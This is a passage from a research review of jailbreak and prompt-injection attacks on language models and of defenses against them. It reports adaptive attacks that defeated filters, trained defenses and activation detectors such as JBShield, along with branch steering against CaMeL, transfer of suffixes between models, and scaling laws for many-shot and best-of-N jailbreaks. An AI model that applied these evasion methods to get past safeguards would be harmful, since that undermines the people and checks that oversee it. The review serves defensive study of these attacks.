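|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks off outside text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
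| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON (secret second run) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Most of the twelve papers had reported attack success rates near zero. On Gemini, five of the seven defenses in the table didn't reach near-zero rates even against the standard attack, so their static results also depended on the model. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but an agent protected by it completed about half as many ordinary tasks.

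The other five defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98 percent of the time against RPO, which adds an optimized safety text to the prompt, and every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which both rely on training. It also got past Data Sentinel and made the model do a different task from the assigned one with more than 80 percent accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

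The search attack succeeded in 69 percent of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted, while the people together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the people, because a scenario counted as a success for them if any of up to several hundred participants solved it, while the search had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the search did better than the other two. Even scenarios that people solved could be hard. In one protected by MELON, at most 2.4 percent of submissions worked on any model.

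The team gave its attackers generous resources because it wanted to know whether each defense could fail, not how much effort an attack would take. The attackers could use details of a defense's design, and the search could also use the filters' confidence scores. The search was allowed 800 queries, but its successful attacks against PIGuard on Gemini typically took only 46. Ma and colleagues gave their attacker less information and fewer attempts, and it got past PIGuard in 4.6 percent of cases on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the gap between their results suggests that a filter can still stop attackers with few resources.

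The twelve results can't be used to rank the defenses, because the team followed each defense's own test procedure. Success could mean a harmful answer for one defense and a fixed phrase in the output for another. The team also tested the defenses one at a time and chose the attack it expected to work best against each.

The three training defenses failed because they trained models on attacks that were prepared in advance or found by weak searches, an approach that had already failed for image classifiers. The filters failed because many successful injections read like ordinary workplace text, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also remove harmless material.

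### Defenses built on an explanation

Unlike the other training defenses, Circuit Breakers rests on a claim about what happens inside the model, namely that the model must form a representation of harmful content before it can write any, whatever the jailbreak looks like. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes training that reroutes these representations so they no longer lead to a harmful answer, while leaving the representations of harmless text nearly unchanged. If the claim is right and the training thorough, the defense should also stop jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

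An early test supported this. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which generates large numbers of optimized suffixes, got past the defense on only 10 of 520 requests. But the 2025 reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time. Derya and Sunar report in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) that Schwinn and Geisler had also reached 100 percent by directly changing the numbers that represent a prompt, which an ordinary user can't do.

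These failures have two possible explanations. A model may produce harmful text without forming the representation that the defense reroutes, as *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) proposes for an attack that combines misleading framing with constraints on the answer's format. Or harmful representations may take many forms, only some of which the training covered, as *AmpleGCG-Plus* suggests.

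The measurements by Chua and colleagues fit the second interpretation somewhat better. In all three attacks they studied, the harmfulness signal was active during the reply, even when the prompt had suppressed it. However, they measured a model without Circuit Breakers. To decide between the two interpretations, someone would have to check whether the rerouting still occurs when an attack succeeds.

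JBShield, a detector, makes a more specific claim. Its designers found that jailbreak prompts activate two concepts inside a model, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaking. For each prompt, the detector computes a score sₜ for the toxic concept and a score sⱼ for the jailbreak concept, each from a single layer, and flags the prompt only if

sₜ ≥ Tₜ and sⱼ ≥ Tⱼ,

where Tₜ and Tⱼ are thresholds. The designers reported that no adaptive suffix attack succeeded on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights.

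Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield in stages on the same model. Suffixes optimized only to suppress the refusal direction succeeded at most 6.1 percent of the time, because JBShield caught nearly all of them. Suffixes that lowered only the toxic score succeeded 50 percent of the time, and suffixes optimized for both aims succeeded 53.4 percent of the time. In that experiment, the toxic score was always below its threshold and the jailbreak score was always above its threshold. When JBShield also adjusted the model's activations after detecting either concept, the success rate was still 30.7 percent.

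Requiring both signals was a design error, because an attacker can escape detection by suppressing one. The first suffixes produced both signals even though the attack wasn't designed to do so, which suggests that JBShield's designers had observed a real regularity in jailbreaks. But the later suffixes show that a jailbreak doesn't need both signals at the layers JBShield reads. The model may still have represented the harm elsewhere, since the last-layer activations for these prompts moved back toward those for openly harmful requests.

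Derya and Sunar used this observation to build a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives a list f of 15 numbers. It then computes how unusual the list is compared with a group of known prompts:

d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)].

Here μ is the group's average list, and Σ describes how much the 15 numbers vary and how they vary together. If the list had only one number, d would be that number's distance from the average in standard deviations. The detector computes a prompt's distance d from a group of harmless prompts and from a group of openly harmful ones, which the model normally refuses anyway. It flags the prompt if it is far from both groups.

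Derya and Sunar's detector caught all 164 of the suffixes made to defeat JBShield. They then attacked the detector themselves with full knowledge of its design. The best attack succeeded 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They suggest that the attacker's aims conflict, because moving the activations away from refusal also makes them look unlike those of a harmless prompt.

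The 7 percent figure applies only to optimized suffixes on one model. The detector caught 58 percent of the fluent prompts written by PAIR, so many jailbreaks could get past it even if the attacker didn't know it was there. Its designers also ran the only adaptive test, and earlier defenders often overlooked weaknesses when they tested their own defenses.

### Restricting what the model may do

Prompt injection can also be explained by the system around the model rather than by its activations. A language model receives the user's request and outside material as one stream of text, and cannot reliably separate instructions from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this to SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the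 structure of the command before inserting the text, so malicious text could not run as a command even if no one recognized it.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, applies the same idea to AI agents:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a program for carrying it out.
2. A second model reads the outside material and extracts information from it, but can't use any tools.
3. Before the program uses a tool, ordinary code checks where each piece of information came from and whether a written policy allows that use.

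If the user asks for a summary of an email, a hidden instruction to forward private documents can't add a forwarding step to the program. *The Attacker Moves Second* left out such designs because its attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

Ma and colleagues did include them. The table shows some of their results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini. Progent restricts which tools an agent may call, and ROPE blocks sensitive actions that use information from untrusted sources.

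| Defense | Standard attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The adaptive attack succeeded against CaMeL at most 1.8 percent of the time on any of five models. Even that rate may overstate the danger. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that in one of the two successes in CaMeL's own evaluation, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check counted this as a successful attack.

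*The LLMbda Calculus* also reports what amounts to an experiment on the supposed cause. In one attack category, 138 of 141 injections succeeded against CaMeL when the researchers turned off its policy checks, and every attack failed with the checks on. The explanation does well on two of the tests that the accounts of activations struggled with, because changing the cause changes the failure and the conditions for safety are clear in advance.

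These defenses make agents less useful. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks under attack with a strong OpenAI model, compared with 84 percent without the defense, but the smaller models that Ma and colleagues used lost far more. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, found that nearly all defenses with near-perfect earlier scores struggled. According to Ma and colleagues, CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. ROPE completed 43.3 percent of them with GPT-4o mini, compared with 46.7 percent for an undefended agent, and let through 2.9 percent of adaptive attacks. But Ma is also the ROPE paper's lead author, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

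The adaptive tests of these designs have also been mild. The attacker in *AutoDojo* doesn't know which defense it faces and gets six rounds. Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent's weakest point, the language model that updates its rules, in tests with a small Qwen model as the agent. The standard attack succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent and 4.2 percent with it. The adaptive attack succeeded against Progent 2.6 percent of the time. They suspect that disguising the malicious action to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to carry it out, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack. Their company builds security tools on this kind of design, so it has an interest in the result.

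Some attacks work without breaking the rules these defenses enforce. If the agent's program adds an email to the calendar when it is a meeting request and archives it otherwise, the sender can choose which happens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever a document says, whoever wrote the document controls the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independent systems left the same few cases unsolved, and attributes this to a limit of the whole approach. These designs also do little to stop injected text that only makes a summary misleading, or jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

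*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the CaMeL design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and adds checks on what they see. A fake cookie notice got past the checks, and so did altered pixels on the screen, an adversarial example of the kind that image classifiers have faced since 2013.

CaMeL is thus the strongest candidate for a defense that has withstood adaptive attack, though it addresses a limited problem and involves a large loss of usefulness. *PISmith* (2026), which trains a language model to write injections, reports that no existing defense in its experiments combined high usefulness with resistance to its attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) offers some evidence that this trade-off may be easing, but its test cases were not adapted to either defense it compared. Those cases succeeded 17.5 percent of the time with no defense and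 2.5 percent with CaMeL, which completed 27.5 percent of tasks. PromptArmor, a filter, let through 7.5 percent and completed 90 percent of tasks. The earlier studies give most reason to distrust this kind of result, a filter's good score on static tests.

### Adding up the surveys

Together with the three surveys of image defenses, the 2025 study gives the following totals. "Broken" includes defenses that attackers only partly defeated.

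| Survey | Defenses tested | Broken | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 42 | 2 |

The surveys don't establish that 95 percent of all defenses fail, because they use different standards for a break and, more importantly, the 44 defenses are not a random sample. In both the 2020 survey and the 2025 study, defenses were chosen to cover a range of ideas, so a single odd proposal counted as much as an approach with dozens of variants.

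The 2018 survey was the least selective. But even if its nine defenses were a random sample of the image defenses of their time, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 45 to 94 percent. The 2025 study excluded the designs most likely to survive, and including CaMeL and a few similar systems would probably have added to the two survivors in the table.

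## Which findings carried over to other models and other attacks

A finding about attacks can generalize to other inputs, to other models, to other kinds of attack, or from images to language. Generalizing in one of these ways doesn't guarantee any of the others. A suffix might get one model to answer almost any harmful request and have no effect on another model. Researchers might also learn how suffixes suppress refusals, then find that role-play prompts work differently.

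### Other inputs

A single attack can work on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found small perturbations that each made a network misclassify most natural images. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes fixed word sequences that cause language models to make errors whatever text they are added to. The triggers also helped to show that the models had learned, for example, to exploit biases in a widely used data set.

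Some jailbreaks are just as general. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the GCG attack, optimized suffixes on 25 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. The suffix made for Vicuna worked on 98 percent of the new requests, and the one made for a small Llama 2 model worked on 84 percent. Jailbreaks can also work across languages. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), which tested ten languages, a logic-based jailbreak raised GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers from 3–8 percent to 44–65 percent, depending on the language.

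In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) asked why some suffixes work on many requests and others on few. They made 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5 percent of the variation in success.

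How far a suffix pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction predicted success much better. Arditi and colleagues had observed this push for one suffix on one small model. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. When Ball and colleagues made the search favor a stronger push, the success rate on a small Llama 3.2 model rose from 1.4 to 2.1 percent in the best of six settings. The gain was small, so the push is probably only part of the cause.

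### Other models

Researchers knew from the start that a perturbation computed for one image classifier often fools another. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also carried over well between networks. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that perturbations carry over because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features.

The 2023 GCG study reported that suffixes transfer between language models too. It optimized suffixes on open models and tested them on commercial ones with 388 harmful requests.

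| Target model | Request alone | Best suffix made on Vicuna | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

The attacks clearly transferred to other models, but the word "universal" in the paper's title is too strong, since almost none worked on Claude 2. The last column also counts a request as a success if any suffix worked, and Google's PaLM 2 had eight chances to answer each prompt.

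Later results were also uneven. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes often transferred from Llama 3.2 to a Qwen model that was easier to jailbreak, but rarely in the other direction. In preliminary tests, *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) measured a 21 percent success rate for attacks moved from open to proprietary models. In two studies from 2024, image jailbreaks did not transfer at all between vision-language models, which take both pictures and text.

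Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the failure with a simple case. Suppose two networks always give the same output but represent their inputs differently inside. The first computes

output = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x, and w is the set of weights that reads it. The second network rotates the representation and adjusts its weights to compensate. Any change to x then has the same effect on both networks. But an attacker who adds δ directly to the representation shifts the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation.

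If Q is random, the second shift is as likely to hurt the attack as to help it. Under the attack that does the most damage to the first network, the average size of the second shift is about √(2/(πH)) of the first, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2 percent.

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks that changed an image's pixels transferred between the classifiers, but attacks that changed the internal layers mostly did not. Attacks that gave language models lists of numbers in place of words also mostly failed to transfer.

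Gupta and colleagues extend their theory to vision-language models by treating a picture as a change to the representation, because these models convert pictures into activations for a language model. That choice looks convenient, since the failures were already known. Better support comes from the new finding that image jailbreaks did transfer between models with closely aligned representations. But the theory doesn't predict how well a text attack will transfer between models that give different outputs. Suffixes optimized on two of 16 vision-language models succeeded on the other 14 at rates from zero to 100 percent.

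### Predicting transfer

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, June 2025) comes closer to such a prediction. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on 20 open models, which gave 380 pairs of models, counting each direction separately. They measured a jailbreak's strength on one model by the average score that Souly and colleagues' judge gave ten replies. They then checked how well this strength predicted success on another model.

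To compare two models' representations, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others whose activations were closest to it in each model. The similarity score is

pairs of neighbors found in both models / pairs found in either model.

If the two lists for every prompt had 50 entries in common, the score would be 50/150, or 0.33. Scores above 0.5 were rare.

Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all the most similar models. Between less similar models, they transferred well for some pairs and poorly for others. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights.

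Angell and colleagues then changed how similar the models were. For three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless prompts. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model became more likely to work on the model it imitated, even though the training included none of that model's answers to harmful requests.

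This finding explains why attacks transfer between models, which another working prompt would not have done. It predicts which models will share a weakness, it covers many kinds of jailbreak, and changing the supposed cause changed the outcome. It is less reliable for predicting when attacks won't transfer, because they can still transfer between models with low similarity.

The causal evidence is incomplete too. To preserve the imitating model's safeguards, the researchers also trained it on 5,120 of its own refusals. Jailbreaks that still worked after this training may have been stronger, which would improve transfer even if similarity had no effect. They chose to measure similarity at the layer where it best predicted transfer, so the correlation may be somewhat lower in new models.

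### Other kinds of attack

*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) looked for something common to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. It measured how far each attack moved a harmful prompt's activations toward those of harmless prompts. In 11 of 12 comparisons across four models, successful attacks ended up closer to the harmless prompts than failed attacks of the same kind. The exception was PAIR on Gemma, a model that barely distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones to begin with.

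Moving closer to harmless prompts seems to help within each kind of attack, but no single distance separates success from failure across all three, which limits any common explanation. On all four models, failed PAIR prompts were closer to the harmless ones than successful GCG prompts were. On the smallest Llama 2 model, the distances were 37.5 for PAIR's failures and 45.5 for GCG's successes. This fits Kirch and colleagues' finding that probes often failed on attacks left out of their training.

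Lin and colleagues also changed GCG to target this movement, and the attack's success rate on a larger Llama 2 model rose from 26 to 62 percent. The movement is therefore useful for an attacker to pursue, even if different attacks need different amounts of it.

### More examples and more tries

Some regularities concern how success grows with the attacker's effort. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled a prompt with up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. If n is the number of examples, the result follows

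−average log P(harmful reply) = C × n^(−α) + K.

C sets the starting difficulty, α sets how quickly more examples help, and K is the level at which they stop helping. Suppose K is 0, C is 8 and α is 0.5. Four examples give 8/√4 = 4, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−4), or about 2 percent. With 64 examples, 8/√64 = 1, and the probability rises to about 37 percent.

The formula fitted models from several developers. It also fitted harmless tasks in which models learn from examples in the prompt, which suggests that the jailbreak uses the same ability. If so, removing the weakness without harming that ability may be difficult. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples and were easier to jailbreak this way.

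Safety training raised C but left α almost unchanged. In the example above, if C doubled to 16, the attacker would need 256 examples to reach the same 37 percent. Anil and colleagues conclude that such training only delays the attack. In their most direct test, they trained models on attacks with up to ten examples and tested them on attacks with up to 30, so the conclusion for much longer prompts is an extrapolation.

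Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied repeated tries instead. They altered each request at random, for example by changing capital letters, until the model gave a harmful answer or the tries ran out. The share of requests that succeed within N tries, ASR, roughly follows

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b).

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, the attack success rate was 41 percent after 100 tries and 78 percent after 10,000. Fitting the formula to these two points gives a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.277, which implies a rate of about 62 percent after 1,000 tries and 88 percent after 100,000. Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the formula to the first 1,000 tries and predicting the rate after about ten times as many. Across text, image and audio attacks, their forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average.

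The success rate grows slowly with more tries because some requests are much harder than others. If every request had the same chance on each try, a success rate of 41 percent after 100 tries would rise to almost 100 percent after 10,000. Requests that are harder on one model also tend to be harder on others, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. The correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5 for a model trained with Circuit Breakers, so this defense seems to protect against different requests.

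The random changes matter more than any particular wording. With 500 tries, randomly altered text requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the same requests repeated unchanged. A text prompt that had worked once worked again only about 30 percent of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that the number of tries means little unless the tries differ, since 10,000 tries with the same prompt and the same reply amount to one.

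### A physical model of repeated tries

In September 2026, Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputed the fixed power law. His model borrows from the physics of particles escaping over barriers. The chance that one reply is harmful is

p = e^(−α − η/T), or 1 if that is smaller.

Here α is the request's basic barrier, unrelated to the α in the many-shot formula. The extra barrier η varies with each random alteration, and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. If α is 2 and η is 1, p is about 5 percent at T = 1 and 8 percent at T = 2. Five numbers describe a whole language model: the average and spread of requests' basic barriers, the average and spread of their susceptibility to alterations, and the correlation between the two.

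Biroli fitted these numbers using up to 100 alterations per request and predicted the results for 10,000. On two Qwen models, his predictions of the share of requests still unbroken were typically within a factor of 1.2. A rival formula with a fixed exponent was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on the other. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after several hundred. Hughes and colleagues had seen hints of this when their forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

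These forecasts support Biroli's assumption about how difficulty varies between requests more than they support the barriers, because with one reply per alteration, the curve depends only on each request's average chance of success. The temperature results are better evidence for the barriers. Using data from T = 1, Biroli predicted success at four other temperatures with 3.7 to 7.5 times less error than a version in which temperature affects both barriers.

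The model covers only independent random alterations, so it doesn't apply to attacks like GCG or PAIR that build on earlier tries. Biroli tested it on five open models with at most 9 billion weights, mostly by adding noise to the numbers that represent a prompt. When people checked one model's replies, only 14 percent of the successes counted by his main judge were actually harmful. The predictions remained accurate with stricter judging, but the fitted barriers changed, so the barriers don't measure real danger.

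### From images to language

The lessons about testing defenses carried over best. Weak tests made defenses look strong in both fields, and attackers who adapted to a detector usually got past it. Training on a fixed set of attacks also failed in both fields.

The best method of attacking image models, following the gradient in tiny steps, did not carry over to language models, because words can't be changed in tiny steps. Defenses that appeared to stop this method on images were often only masking the gradient. In the GCG study, two earlier gradient methods never succeeded when used against Llama 2 on one harmful request at a time. GCG, which uses the gradient only as a rough guide, succeeded on 56 percent of the requests. *The Attacker Moves Second* later relied mainly on other methods. Most of the 34 jailbreak methods that Xu and colleagues catalogued require only the ability to query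 a model.

Language also lacks a natural perturbation budget. Researchers could limit the number of tries instead, since tries can be counted and success grows fairly regularly with them, but the same limit would restrict some attacks much more than others. When Hughes and colleagues combined random alterations with many-shot examples on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tries needed for a 74 percent success rate fell from about 6,000 to 274. A limit of 1,000 tries would therefore let the combined attack reach that rate, but not random alterations alone.

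| Finding | Other inputs | Other models | Other kinds of attack | From images to language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed change can cause many failures | Yes | Often, but unevenly | Yes, for perturbations, word triggers and suffixes | Yes |
| Similar representations make transfer likelier | Yes, on 313 requests | Yes, on 20 open models | Yes, with 33 strategies pooled | Shared features may play this role for images |
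| Suffixes work by pushing activations away from refusal | Yes | Yes, on four open models | Partly, with no common threshold | Image classifiers have no refusals |
| Success grows regularly with random tries | Yes, for text, images and audio | Yes, at different rates | Not established for attacks that learn from earlier tries | Not tested on image classifiers |
| Static tests overstate a defense's strength | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
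| Training on fixed attacks leaves gaps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Following the slope is the strongest attack | Yes, for images | Yes, for image classifiers | Fails against masking unless adapted | No |

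## Does the field make progress, and which research lasts?

A result is cumulative if later researchers can use it without redoing the work behind it. The smoothing theorem of Cohen and colleagues is cumulative because anyone can apply its formula to a new classifier without proving it again. Attack success rates are usually not cumulative. If a rate was measured on a model that the developer has since withdrawn, using a judge that miscounts successes, the next team has to repeat the experiment before it can compare its own results with that rate.

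The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of progress, since a single program or proof can be useful to a field for years and thousands of papers may contain little that anyone can reuse. Some researchers have tried to make jailbreak results reusable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes JailbreakBench, which archives the prompts that attacks produce so that other teams can compare methods on them without rebuilding each attack. The archive can't be the only test of a new defense, though, because its prompts were written before the defense existed and aren't adapted to it.

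### Three reasons for pessimism

Rando and colleagues fear that research on language models is not building up this kind of knowledge. They argue that its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems, most of which also remain unsolved. They presented the argument in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in a paper titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The abstract is more cautious than the title and says only that another decade of work may be failing to produce meaningful progress.

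Their first premise is that the field's problems have become less precisely defined. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change to the image stays within a set limit and the model misclassifies it. With a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful, and reasonable people disagree. Rando and colleagues find the same loss of precision in machine unlearning. It once meant removing the influence of a single training record, so that nobody could tell the model from one trained without it, and researchers found exact ways to do this. With language models, the aim is often to remove a whole subject, such as biological weapons, while keeping related biology, and nobody has defined the boundary between them.

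The problems are harder to solve for language models because words can't change in tiny steps. An attacker on an image classifier can follow the gradient to an input near the worst case, but in early 2025 people still found better jailbreaks than search programs did. The lack of a strong search also hurts defenders. Adversarial training and certification relied on strong searches and fixed limits on the attacker, and Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defenses without them.

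Part of this premise is out of date. By October 2025, the automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* was already outperforming some human attackers, and attack programs have improved since. Defenders can now train and test against stronger automated attacks, though they still don't know how far these attacks are from the worst case.

Language models usually judge the answers, which makes evaluation harder because a judge's errors can favor a particular defense. In the extreme case, a defense runs the same judge on every answer and blocks whatever the judge would count as harmful. It gets a perfect score, even though any harmful answer the judge misses still reaches the attacker. Developers also update commercial models without announcing it, so two teams that test the same product a month apart may be testing different systems.

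Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that a check used to catch flawed tests of image defenses no longer works for language models. If an image defense withstood an unlimited attacker, that was a sign the test was flawed. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, so their failure doesn't indicate a flawed test.

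These premises support a conclusion about difficulty, but they don't establish the claim in the later title. The third premise makes that claim harder to defend, because researchers who can't reliably measure progress also can't reliably tell when there is none.

### Four replies

One objection Rando and colleagues discuss is that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. A budget of 8/255 was never a realistic limit on attackers. Researchers could invent similar limits for jailbreaks, such as letting an attacker change only a prefix of fixed length, but they have mostly chosen to study unlimited attackers. The shift to real problems explains why the results are untidy, but it doesn't show that they add up to an understanding of why models fail.

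Prompt injection supports the objection better than jailbreaks do. Rando and colleagues grant that the attacker's goal in prompt injection is often clear, since a test can check whether the agent sent the email. CaMeL's rules about which information may reach which tool are exact enough for ordinary code to enforce. Precise definitions have therefore been possible for at least one real security problem, even if the rules cover only part of it.

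Jailbreaks might also be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. A chatbot only has to withhold certain information from everyone, whereas an image classifier has to recognize guacamole in pictures of guacamole but never in pictures of cats. But an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are individually harmless, so it's unclear which answers the chatbot should withhold. Some researchers hope to block jailbreaks by reading a model's activations. Rando and colleagues are skeptical, because detectors for altered images also looked promising until new attacks defeated them. JBShield was later defeated in the same way.

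A more practical objection is that developers can surround a model with filters and monitors, and make failures rare enough without solving the underlying problem. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers protect users, but worry that outsiders can't properly study a complicated system whose parts are secret. They point to other areas of security where obstacles to outside research led to serious breaches. Both sides can be right, because a company can make attacks harder without outsiders learning why.

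The remaining objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be true of typical attacks but that the worst case has barely improved. Since then, several groups have measured how much effort it takes to break the safeguards on commercial models.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, works with developers to test safeguards. Its staff look for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods of getting harmful help across a range of requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes one model that took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies gives the times as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one.

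The table puts these figures beside other comparisons from the talk and a separate study by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit.

| What the testers compared | Easiest to break | Hardest to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of harmful request | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours, for biological misuse |
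| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Four leading models in July 2026, FAR.AI's estimated cost | $58 | More than $14,000, with no universal jailbreak found |

The first row is evidence of real improvement, but the ratio of 40 is approximate, because Davies calls time a rough metric. The team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes measure the time to apply a known method, while the seven hours probably include the search for a new one. The comparison also covers only one subject. The AI Security Institute reports that attacks take more effort than before only for certain models and kinds of request, and it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

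Davies attributes the gains to developers' investment in extra training and in separate classifiers that watch for harmful conversations. Greater capability alone did not make models safe, since Davies reports that in a public attack competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance (R² = 0.097). The investment also explains the second row, because developers have concentrated their effort on the most dangerous subjects. Models whose weights anyone can download have improved much less, because an attacker can remove the safeguards.

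FAR.AI measured attackers' effort in money for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers split known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined these automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and they calculated what finding one would cost an attacker with the same tools. For Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, finding an attack that worked in every area tested would cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone would cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost less than $300. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack.

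This comparison is informative because all four models faced the same attacks, but it is a weak test of the two that survived. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explains that the roughly 1,500 combined attacks were deliberately not adapted to the models' refusals. The $14,000 figure is therefore an estimate for an attacker who keeps using this method, and a skilled attacker might need much less.

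Other tests of the same two models make that likely. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's published test results, reports that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks before release. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute had earlier found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied.

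Amazon found a jailbreak that made Claude Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, this reportedly led the US government to bar non-citizens from using the model in June 2026. Anthropic suspended it for everyone and brought it back at the end of the month with a new system for detecting jailbreaks.

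Developers' own figures show that models have become much better at resisting typical attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of attempted prompt injections the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

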